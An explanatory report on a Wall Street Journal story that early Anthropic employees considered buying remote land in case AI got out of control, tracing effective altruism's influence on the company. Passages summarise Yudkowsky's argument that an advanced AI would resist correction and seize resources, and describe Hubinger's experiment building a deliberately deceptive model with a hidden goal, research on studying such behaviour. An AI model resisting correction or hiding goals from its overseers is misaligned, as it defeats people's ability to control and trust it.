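# The Wall Street Journal's report that early Anthropic employees considered buying remote land in case AI got out of control

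## What the Journal reported

In late September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that some early employees of Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, had considered buying remote land in the United States to flee to if artificial intelligence got out of control. According to *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* ("Even the developers are afraid"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, the idea came up in an investigation of how the effective altruism movement had shaped Anthropic's safety culture.

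This account is based on retellings by ynet and other outlets, not on the Journal's own text. The retellings agree that early Anthropic employees took an interest in remote American land because they feared AI. They disagree on whether those employees had once talked about buying land, were still thinking about it in autumn 2026, or were already preparing shelters. They also omit the Journal's headline, its reporters' names and its sources for the claim, so readers cannot judge from them how well the Journal had established it.

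### The company and the terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, founded the company in 2021 with other former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They left OpenAI after disagreements over organisational responsibilities and AI safety, according to *Anthropic CEO suggested video games could ease AI job-loss unrest, report says*, a summary of a later Journal article by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in the magazine Fortune, described a company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity".

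Anthropic is also now one of the most valuable companies in the world, worth about $1.18 trillion according to Yeni Şafak. In November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut in history. The Week's *Anthropic* put its staff at 5,300, nearly all of them millionaires. In the prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic told investors that sufficiently advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who worried about a disaster was therefore not at odds with the company.

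Effective altruism, or EA, is a loosely defined movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. The philosopher Richard Chappell named its three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk in *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP published in The Standard. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, explains that followers look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. Amodei denies being part of the movement, though many people close to him belong to it.

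Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that the welfare of future generations is a key moral priority today. Longtermists give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because such an event would take away everything later generations might have had. The usual worry about AI is loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems.

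Safety culture means the shared beliefs, habits and rules by which an organisation handles the dangers of its own work. In Adevărul's *Cum se pregătesc Anthropic, OpenAI și alte companii pentru posibile consecințe catastrofale*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the news site Axios, a former OpenAI safety employee calls the lack of such a culture AI's main problem and says that aviation and nuclear power developed one long ago.

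Ynet's writer presents effective altruism as having shaped Anthropic's culture to the point where staff looked into buying land. The movement can plausibly account for the fear, but it is a poorer explanation of the wish for a private refuge, because effective altruists try to weigh everyone's welfare impartially. *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist reprinted in Hindustan Times, criticises the movement's moral arithmetic for downplaying duties such as "look after your family". Saving a few employees and their relatives would count for little in that arithmetic, unless the refuge were meant to carry humanity through a catastrophe, and the retellings contain no hint of that. Ordinary self-preservation probably explains much of the interest in land. It is unclear whether the Journal's reporters drew the causal link themselves or ynet's writer made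 it stronger.

### When the article appeared

The Journal most likely published the story on Saturday 26 September 2026 or just before. The evidence is a brief on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026) ("Anthropic employees secretly plan refuge in case AI escapes control"). DoNews posted the brief on the evening of 27 September and dated the Journal's story to the previous day.

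This dating is uncertain because the brief cites "public reports" without naming the Journal. The connection depends on the match in content, since both describe early Anthropic employees, land in remote parts of the United States, and AI out of control. Another outlet could have run the story first. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026) ("Building AI while digging bunkers: what are Silicon Valley's elites afraid of?"), a Chinese essay published on 9 October, allows for this by crediting "the Wall Street Journal and other media". But two independent stories about the same unusual idea are unlikely to have appeared within a few days of each other, so a single article around 26 September is the simpler explanation.

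The story then spread for about two weeks. The ynet article was circulating by about 4 October. On 6 October, Vesti.az, a Russian-language site in Azerbaijan, published *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) ("Anthropic discussed a refuge in case of an AI catastrophe").

The Journal published several articles about Anthropic that autumn. Yeni Şafak summarised its 22 November profile of the Amodei siblings, best known for Dario Amodei's suggestion, while still at OpenAI, that immersive video games might ease unrest over lost jobs. A Greek article from late November, madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, draws on what it calls an extensive Journal report about Anthropic and effective altruism. It cites at least 50 past and present employees, investors and executives who had pledged to give away a tenth of their income. The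 Journal report's subject fits the investigation that ynet described, but it could equally be a separate piece written around the stock market debut. The Greek article contains nothing about land that would settle which it is.

### From "considered" to "building"

Four outlets reported the idea of buying land. In translation, their central claims differ on what the employees did, when they did it and what they feared.

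| Retelling | Date (2026) | What the employees did | When | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNews | 27 September | Planned to buy land and build hidden shelters | Now | AI escaping control and turning on people |
| ynet | About 4 October | Examined buying isolated land as an escape plan | In the past, no year given | AI escaping control and harming humanity |
| Vesti.az | 6 October | Seriously discussed buying plots of land | Early in the company's life | Collapse of civilisation caused by AI |
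| Huxiu | 9 October | Considered buying land, to get out quickly | Now | AI "going wrong" |

The DoNews brief is the earliest of the four and makes the strongest central claim. Vesti.az, which covered the story more than a week later, makes the most careful one, stating that the employees had discussed such plans but had not completed a purchase. Since the claims did not grow stronger over time, the outlets were probably not copying one another in sequence. More likely, each worked from the Journal's article, or from a summary of it, and introduced its own distortions.

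Ynet exaggerated the story within a single article. Near the top, the writer says early employees "examined" a purchase. Further down, he or she treats it as established that senior engineers are physically preparing to escape, and by the end says they chose to build themselves bunkers. The writer adds no new facts between the first statement and the last. The bunkers appear in a passage of opinion about who should make decisions on AI, where the writer uses them to portray engineers as people who cannot be trusted with the job.

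Most of the material on shelters in Nie Feng's Huxiu essay concerns rich men who have acquired property, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who is having an underground shelter built in Hawaii. Nie writes only that some early Anthropic employees are "considering" buying land. But the essay's summary describes both groups as "preparing private shelters", and the headline refers to elites digging bunkers. Somebody who read only the headline would think that Anthropic staff had begun construction.

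Nie's sentence also moves the idea into the present. Chinese verbs have no tense, so an English "considered" needs another word to place it in the past. Nie instead wrote 正考虑, which means "are now considering". This may be just a slip in translation, but it changes the story from a worry in a young start-up some years ago to a current project among the staff of a trillion-dollar company. Nie also put the words "when AI goes wrong" in quotation marks. They may be a translation of the Journal's own phrase, and if so they are the closest thing to its wording in any of the four.

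According to a disclaimer under the DoNews brief, an AI model generated the text automatically, and it is for reference only. Language models that summarise news can turn a possibility into an intention or add a detail that seems to fit the story. "Hidden shelters" could be such an addition, or it could come from the Journal. Readers can't tell which because the brief names no source, so its version should be given the least weight.

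With the inflated passages set aside, the fairly stable claim is that some early employees discussed or looked into buying remote land in the United States as a refuge from an AI catastrophe. Vesti.az, Huxiu and ynet all trace this claim to the Journal, so their agreement adds little support for it.

### The Slack channel and the company's reply

The DoNews brief adds that the planning took place in a private channel on the workplace messaging service Slack, where employees often played out doomsday scenarios, and that the group had a creed, roughly "nothing will ever be calm again". It also reports Anthropic's reply that its more than 3,500 employees hold varied views and that discussions of this kind are normal reflection on the ethics of technology.

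The channel, the creed and the reply are all unconfirmed. Neither ynet's writer nor Nie mentioned them, although both would have had good reason to include a secret channel with an ominous motto. The specific details count slightly in their favour, since a private Slack channel is an odd thing for a summarising model to make up. If the creed is real, its original English wording may be quite different, because it has been translated into Chinese and back.

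The later Journal profile quotes Slack messages, but they came from Amodei's time at OpenAI and concerned unemployment. They are not evidence either way on whether Anthropic staff had a channel about the end of the world.

The reply is believable in outline, since a company with thousands of employees would naturally say that a few of them do not speak for the rest. The headcount is harder to explain, because going from "more than 3,500" in September to 5,300 in late November would mean growth of about half in two months, unless the lower figure was out of date or the model got it wrong. If the reply is authentic, Anthropic did not, in DoNews's version, dispute that the conversations took place or address whether anyone had bought land. The model may also have added the remark about the ethics of technology to a much shorter statement about varied views.

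### What is still unknown

The retellings do not give the number of employees involved. DoNews has "several" and Huxiu "some", which could mean a few people or a large share of a small company. They name nobody, so readers cannot tell whether any of the founders took part or whether those involved still work at Anthropic.

It is also unclear when the employees considered buying land. "Early employee" describes when a person joined, and someone who joined in 2021 could have started looking at land in 2025. Only Vesti.az places the discussion in the company's early period. The date affects how to interpret the idea, because AI systems in 2021 were far weaker than those of 2026, and fear at that stage would have rested mostly on forecasts and arguments about future systems.

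The four outlets also do not identify a state, price or size for the land. No purchase has come to light, and Vesti.az explicitly rules out a completed one in the Journal's account. Someone may still have bought a property privately, before or afterwards, without telling colleagues or reporters. It is also unclear whether the employees meant to pool their money or were each thinking only of a family retreat, and whether Anthropic's management knew.

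The outlets describe the danger differently. Vesti.az refers to a collapse of civilisation, which suggests failed power grids and empty shops, and living far from cities might help with those for a while. Ynet refers to machines that escape human control and harm humanity, and it is far from clear that remote land would offer protection from them. The employees may have had one of these dangers in mind, or both, or nothing so definite.

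## How effective altruism reached Anthropic's founders, 2006–2020

When Dario Amodei first came across the effective altruism movement in the late 2000s, its followers were mostly asking which charities saved the most lives per dollar. Over the next decade, many of them concluded that AI might kill everyone. By 2020, Amodei and the other future founders of Anthropic were worried enough about AI to leave OpenAI and start their own company.

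### The drowning child and the charity evaluators

The Standard traces the movement's ideas to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer and an argument he made in 1972, in the essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it, and can save the child at the cost of some ruined clothes. Almost everybody agrees that the passer-by should wade in. Singer used that agreement to support a much more demanding conclusion:

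1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money to relief organisations, and what they would give up matters far less.
4. They therefore ought to give.

The premises make no exception for distance, so a child dying of hunger abroad has the same claim on the passer-by as the child in the pond. Critics object that this is too demanding. If the argument is taken literally, donors must keep giving until another gift would hurt them about as much as it helped anyone else. Singer also offered a milder version, in which people need only give up things of no moral significance, such as clothes they don't need.

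Donors had trouble finding out whether their money prevented any deaths. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told AFP that people who rated charities used to look at measures such as overheads and executive pay. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does with its money. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income, which turned Singer's open-ended demand into one an ordinary professional could meet.

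The movement's followers also applied this arithmetic to their own careers. Karen Hao recounts in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), that MacAskill compared a graduate who works for a charity with one who gets rich and gives the money away in a 2013 paper. In his example, the rich graduate might pay for two charity workers, each at an organisation ten times as cost-effective. Half of the good done by the graduate at the charity would have happened anyway, which doubles the gap. MacAskill multiplied two by ten by two and valued getting rich and giving at forty times the charity job. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, and she has a point, because a different guess at any step would change the answer a great deal. This weakness is more serious in estimates about AI.

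### From poverty to extinction

MacAskill's calculation is an example of expected value, which is found by multiplying how good or bad each possible result would be by its probability, then adding up the products. Longtermists apply the same method to the whole future of humanity. They assume that a person born in a thousand years counts as much as one alive today, that humanity would have an enormous number of descendants if it survived, and that people now can make extinction less likely.

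Suppose a foundation can fund either a health programme that will certainly save one million lives or a research programme that will lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. About eight billion people are alive, so if the foundation counts only them, the research saves 800,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the health programme. Now suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. If the foundation counts them too, the research saves about 100 million lives in expectation, about a hundred times as many as the health programme.

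Some philosophers reject that change because they think failing to bring people into existence harms nobody, so losing future generations makes extinction only slightly worse. The best-known objection accepts that future people count but disputes multiplying their number by a tiny probability. If the future could hold a hundred million trillion people, a project with one chance in a trillion of saving it also has an expected value of 100 million lives. The foundation would then have to rank a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing far above one that will certainly save a million people. Nobody can measure a probability of one in a trillion either, so people can win the argument by imagining a larger future. Philosophers call a willingness to accept such rankings "fanaticism".

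People who worry about AI usually reply that they do not think the risk is tiny. Amodei has put the chance that AI development goes very, very badly at 25 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile by the technology site The Information. If the risk is that high, the case for reducing it no longer depends on distant generations. If "very badly" meant the death of everyone alive, a 25 per cent risk would equal two billion expected deaths, and a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 20 million people in expectation.

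The reply is good on the size of the danger, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. A risk can be large even if one person's chance of preventing the disaster is minute, and the value of a donation or a career depends on that chance. The 25 per cent figure is also a personal judgement, and a "very bad" outcome could fall well short of extinction.

High estimates of the risk from AI help explain the interest in land. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of disaster within their own lifetime has reason to fear for themselves, whether or not they accept longtermism. Caring about AI only for the sake of people in the year 3000 would not be a reason to want a house in the wilderness.

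### What the rationalists added

Much of the fear of AI among effective altruists came from the rationalists, an online community around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, rather than from Singer's argument or GiveWell's spreadsheets. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s, before effective altruism had a name, that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

In his argument, engineers build a system far more capable than people but don't know how to give it exactly the aims they want. Whatever its aims, it will achieve them more easily if nobody can switch it off and it controls more energy, materials and computers. So even if it hates nobody, it has a reason to resist correction and to take resources that people need to live. Critics doubt that trained systems have such stable aims, or that engineers would fail to notice and fix the problem in weaker systems first. In the 2000s, people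 had to judge these claims by reasoning alone because no AI existed on which to test them.

The rationalists also habitually attached probabilities to their beliefs, which suited effective altruists well. According to The Standard, the two movements share many members and ideas. Hao describes a shared vocabulary that later spread through the AI industry. A person's "timeline" is how soon they expect AI to reach major milestones, and their "p(doom)" is the probability they give to a catastrophe.

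In 2011 GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership later became Open Philanthropy and began to fund AI safety research. Hao cites estimates that AI safety work with ties to effective altruism received an average of less than $50 million a year in the seven years before 2021. That was small by the technology industry's standards, but enough for people to make careers in AI safety.

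Hao, a harsh critic of the movement, writes that its followers in Silicon Valley mostly worked with, lived with and dated one another, and that newcomers quickly absorbed a set of dogmas. If that is even partly right, a high p(doom) shared among friends is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who learn their arguments from each other tend to reach similar estimates. A conversation about fleeing to remote land would also seem less strange to them than to outsiders.

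### The Amodeis and Holden Karnofsky

Amodei became interested in AI before he became interested in effective altruism. In Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a Financial Times interview, he says that *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, inspired him in 2005. He found parts of the book far-fetched but took from it the idea that exponential growth in computing power would eventually produce human-level AI. Kurzweil is an optimist, and nothing in the interview suggests that Amodei feared AI at that stage.

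In 2006 his father, Riccardo, died of hepatitis C, a disease that became widely curable not long afterwards. Amodei has named this loss as a reason to build AI that speeds up medical research. He bristles at being taken for somebody who only wants to slow technology down. "I get really angry when someone's like, 'This guy's a doomer'", he said in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *Who are Dario and Daniela Amodei?*

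Infobae's *Los hermanos Amodei y la cultura singular que convirtió a Anthropic en* (2026) reports that he discovered GiveWell after his father's death and that its articles introduced him to effective altruism. GiveWell did not exist before 2007, so he must have found it that year or later, while he was a graduate student at Princeton. CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* reports that he blogged about deciding to donate $10,000, a large sum for a doctoral student, through GiveWell, and that in 2010 he was among the first to sign the Giving What We Can pledge.

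Daniela Amodei shared the interest. When her brother came home from Princeton, they talked late into the night about how to do good, according to Báo Mới's *Cặp anh em xây đế chế Anthropic bằng văn hóa 'khác thường'*. She studied literature, worked in international development in Washington and spent five months in Uganda on a training programme, according to Vlădescu (2026) in *Cine sunt frații Amodei, fondatorii Anthropic*. In 2013 she returned to San Francisco to work for the payments company Stripe.

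That year she, her brother and Karnofsky moved into a shared house in the Glen Park neighbourhood. *They Run Anthropic. They Want to Keep It Weird*, the Journal's profile of the siblings (Jin, Zeff and Hagey, 2026), mentions the house. The profile went online on the evening of 20 November, two days before the date Yeni Şafak gives. According to Infobae's retelling, more than half of Anthropic's founding team lived in the house at some point, which means at least four people if "founding team" refers to the seven co-founders.

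The residents mixed philanthropy with jokes. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei invented a "Power Smoothie" of blueberries and kale, meant to provide the most nutrition for the least animal suffering. In 2016 Karnofsky proposed to Daniela with a feature-length film starring the couple's 50 stuffed animals, and in their wedding invitation the next year they asked for donations instead of presents. She still lives in the house with Karnofsky and their two children, according to Freedom Bunker.

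Karnofsky had ties to nearly every part of this history. He co-founded the charity evaluator that drew Dario Amodei to the movement, lived with Amodei, married his sister and helped set up Open Philanthropy. He also sat on OpenAI's board and joined Anthropic in 2025.

In an earlier Journal feature, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Keach Hagey describes an argument in early 2016 in a house on Delano Avenue, probably the same house. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a friend of Daniela's from Stripe, said that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei doubted that it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions to the public. Amodei thought it better to tell the government first.

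So at least five years before Anthropic existed, some people around its founders already believed that AI might transform the world, and were unsure how much of this to tell the public. Hagey doesn't mention land or a refuge in her feature, but her subject was the quarrel with OpenAI, so the omission is only slight evidence that the idea never came up in the house.

### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, and his sister Daniela followed in 2018. He became its research director and later vice-president of research, and he and his team built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the end of 2020 both were leaving the company.

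The founders' own explanation is that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, as they told Vox for *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. OpenAI declined to comment. Fortune (2025) reports that the founders were also concerned that OpenAI, under its chief executive, Sam Altman, was focusing too much on products and too little on safety research. Amodei later also spoke of a lack of trust in Altman, according to CNN.

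Events at the time support the claim that he was worried. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team feared that the model might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things a person can. 凤凰网 reports that this concern delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. The team badly overestimated the danger, since GPT-3 came nowhere near AGI, but its members acted on their fear when doing so was expensive.

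Amodei was also unusually secretive. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection, handed colleagues printed copies, and made many of his team's Slack channels private. According to DoNews, Anthropic employees played out doomsday scenarios in a private channel. That would fit his habit, but many companies have private channels, and the habit does not confirm that this one existed.

Hagey's feature offers a less flattering account, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. In it the founders did have concerns about safety, but years of fighting over power and credit also drove them out:

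- In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, had Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, list what every employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff lost their jobs, which horrified Amodei.
- That autumn Brockman suggested selling AGI to governments, including those of Russia and China. Amodei thought this close to treason and considered quitting.
- In 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the same two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.
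- The Amodeis kept Brockman off the project to build language models. Daniela, who was co-leading it, offered to step down rather than let him join.
- Amodei was angry to find out that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him.

In early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. When Altman came to Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

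Hao's account combines the two explanations. She says Amodei and his allies disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilisation. Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear therefore looked to Amodei like a danger to humanity, while others might have seen it as normal behaviour for an executive. Her account is persuasive about the conflicting promises, because someone who thinks a company may build the most dangerous technology in history will care whether its chief executive keeps his word. It is much less persuasive about the anger over the Obama meeting, which looks like wounded pride.

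The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* likewise finds plenty in Hagey's evidence to support the safety story, as well as personal slights and power struggles. Her interviewees were also recalling the split in 2026, when the two companies were bitter rivals and both were preparing to sell shares, so each side had a reason to remember it in a way that suited them.

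A memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI is better evidence of what he wanted then. In it, he distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by building and selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was three parts public good to one part market. He could have written this out of concern for safety or because he wanted his own company, but it at least shows that he had a different kind of organisation in mind.

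Effective altruism played a part in this, but it did not determine who left. Brockman had also become interested in some of the movement's ideas through Karnofsky, and he stayed. Fear of AI alone does not explain founding an AI company, since a frightened person could just as well campaign against the technology or leave the field. The other reason is the belief that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of the movement, told CNN that everyone should ask how much the future depends on a founder who believes that he alone can protect humanity from his own invention.

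Nearly a dozen other employees left with the siblings, by Hagey's count. Five became co-founders of Anthropic, and the rest were presumably among its first staff. So the early employees who considered buying land may have included people who had been through these arguments at OpenAI.

### What the siblings say about the movement now

Both Amodeis deny that they are effective altruists. Dario told The New York Times in 2023 that he was "sympathetic" to the movement's ideas but against "dividing people up into tribes". Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not "identify with that terminology". By then the label had become an embarrassment. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone to prison for fraud. He had been the movement's best-known donor and an early investor in Anthropic.

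The denials may be sincere, since people can agree with much of a movement without wanting to belong to it. But the denials concern the label more than the movement's ideas or institutions. Daniela has sat on GiveWell's board since 2023, and both siblings have promised most of their Anthropic shares to charity. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, openly adopted the label before the company existed. In 2019 he published a blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

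## Anthropic's early culture and safety rules, 2021–2026

Many of Anthropic's first employees shared Mann's enthusiasm for effective altruism. According to Nolan, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism. The Journal reported, according to ynet, that the movement shaped the company's safety culture. There is good evidence for this in who funded, joined and oversaw Anthropic. The evidence is weaker for the safety rules themselves, which also owe a lot to the founders' years at OpenAI, ordinary engineering and the need for money.

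### The first investors

According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in its Series A, a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, led the round. EA Crux Project, an online reference site, puts Anthropic's value just before the sale at $550 million, so investors in the round would have received about 18 per cent of the company. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, bought shares in this round and an earlier one.

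The Series A investors also had a seat on the board. Vox reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, held it in 2023. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and a venture capitalist, so the movement's funders could influence the board's decisions but did not control them.

Sam Bankman-Fried invested far more, about $500 million, but had less say in the company. CNN dates his investment to 2021, while Roose (2023), in the New York Times article *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, dates it to 2022. Tallinn has written that FTX took no part in the first round and bought non-voting shares later, after Anthropic had already made considerable progress. His account fits the 2022 date better. FTX's stake was about 8 per cent, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the bankrupt exchange's administrators sold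 shares for a reported $884 million in 2024.

Tallinn thinks Anthropic would exist even without effective altruists' money, because its founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. He thinks they turned to investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to steer the early strategy. He has a motive for saying so, since people who fear AI often criticise him for funding it. But by mid-2023 Anthropic had raised more than $1 billion from investors including Google and Salesforce, so conventional money was soon available. If Tallinn is right, the founders chose backers who suited beliefs they already held, and the choice is weaker evidence of where those beliefs came from.

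### Pledges and head counts

All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. At the price of the November 2026 stock market listing, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable and sets no timetable. The founders could also put the shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds, so working charities might not receive the money soon.

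Anthropic also matches shares that its employees give to charity. According to one employee, the company adds three shares for each one given by early staff, on up to half of their holding, and one for each one given by later recruits, on up to a quarter. An early employee with shares worth $10 million can therefore give $5 million, and Anthropic will add $15 million. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Participation is a poor measure of belief in effective altruism, because the match is generous enough to attract anyone who wants to support a charity and reduce a large tax bill.

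The Giving What We Can pledge is a better sign. In Infobae's version of the Journal's count, the 50 or more signatories are all present or former employees, while Madata's version also includes investors. Three of the seven co-founders, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have signed. So have Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles for Claude's behaviour, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026).

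Fifty people would be about 1 per cent of Anthropic's current staff of 5,300, but the company employed only about forty people in autumn 2022. If 15 of the signatories had joined by then, they made up more than a third of the staff. The retellings don't give their joining dates, so the real share could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism have weakened as the company has grown, but they are still closer than its rivals'. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Transformer is also close to the movement, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

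### Working there in 2022 and 2023

Ivan Vendrov had a junior job at Anthropic in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the office. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023, when the company occupied two cramped floors in San Francisco's Financial District. Vendrov warns readers not to take the memoir as a description of Anthropic. He wrote very little down at the time, so he gives only the gist of conversations, and he has changed some personal details. He favors emotional moments because he remembers them best and can share them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He also soon became unhappy in the job, which may have made his account more negative.

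At lunch one day, somebody said they were all there because they were worried about "x-risk", short for existential risk. One of Vendrov's teammates disagreed, saying that some of them just thought the technology was really cool and wanted to build things with it. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and the conversation moved on. Fear of a catastrophe was evidently the expected reason for working at Anthropic, since the teammate's answer made the table uncomfortable, but the teammate could still give a different reason in front of colleagues.

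Before Vendrov started at Anthropic, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and told him that all the co-founders had made the pledge. Vendrov said yes, though he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. The founders now promise 80 per cent, so either they raised their pledge later, the recruiter was asking less of ordinary staff, or Vendrov has the number wrong. Asking this during hiring would favour people who already thought like effective altruists, and would teach everyone else what their colleagues admired.

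One evening the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder complained on Slack that this set the wrong tone and said he would rather serve rice and beans. The kitchen still stocked what Vendrov considers the best croissants in the country.

Much of what Vendrov describes has no particular connection with effective altruism. An FBI agent told a staff meeting that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company. By November 2022, Vendrov had noticed that Anthropic was pursuing dull products, such as automated customer support, to bring in revenue that would help it raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. When he told his manager he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours.

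By July 2023 Anthropic had 160 employees. Roose spent several weeks among them and found dread to be a dominant theme. One worker often had trouble falling asleep because he was so worried about AI. Another estimated a 20 per cent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and a history of that project was popular reading. Roose also heard effective altruist jargon and saw clothes and bags from the movement's conferences.

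The company had invited Roose in and stood to gain from his impression, since a frightened staff made its technology look powerful and its managers look honest. But Vendrov's memoir, written long after he left that small office and hardly flattering, supports Roose on the main point. Ben Mann had publicly called himself an effective altruist four years earlier, yet he was the least worried person Roose met there, which doesn't fit well with the idea that effective altruism produced the dread.

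Some employees designed experiments to test their fears. A Vox reporter watched Hubinger present a plan to build a version of Claude that lied. His team would give it one goal that users knew about, such as being helpful without causing harm, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They would then apply a standard training method, in which a model learns from human judgements of its answers, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that it would, because training might remove simple deception just because it was inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the deception did disappear, the team might have failed to make the model deceptive enough. Rationalists had long worried about AI that hides its aims, but Hubinger's approach of building in a fault on purpose to see whether the repair works is normal engineering.

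Anthropic has tried to keep hiring people who share this outlook. All candidates go through a culture interview, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Axios also reports that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Anthropic points to its low "regrettable attrition", the departures it would have liked to prevent, which was 1 per cent over the year to September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). But few employees would leave just before a listing that was about to make them millionaires, whatever they thought of the culture.

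### The corporation and the trust

The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a kind of American company that must weigh the public good as well as its shareholders' returns. This gives the directors some protection if shareholders sue them for failing to maximise profit. Daniela Amodei told Vox that investors who cared only about returns might not be right for Anthropic. The legal form allows the directors to put safety first, but it doesn't force them to stop training a dangerous model. Many companies with no link to effective altruism use the same form.

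The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, is more unusual. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, that let it elect and remove directors. It cannot sell the shares, and they pay no dividends. Under the original plan, the trust would gradually gain the power to choose three of five directors as time passed and the company raised more money. It can now elect the majority of a board of seven. The trustees receive modest pay and no equity, so they don't get richer if Anthropic grows faster. They choose their own successors, and Anthropic's executives cannot veto the choice.

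The trust has only indirect power over which models Anthropic trains or releases. A majority of the board could overrule or replace managers who ignored a danger, and the trust could replace directors who failed to act. Vox wrote that the hope was for the trust to act as a kind of "kill switch".

Effective altruism had a clear influence on who held that switch. Three of the first five trustees had close connections to it:

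- Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures, a foundation that supports the movement's projects.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell.
- Paul Christiano, who ran a centre for AI safety research, had shared a house with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky.

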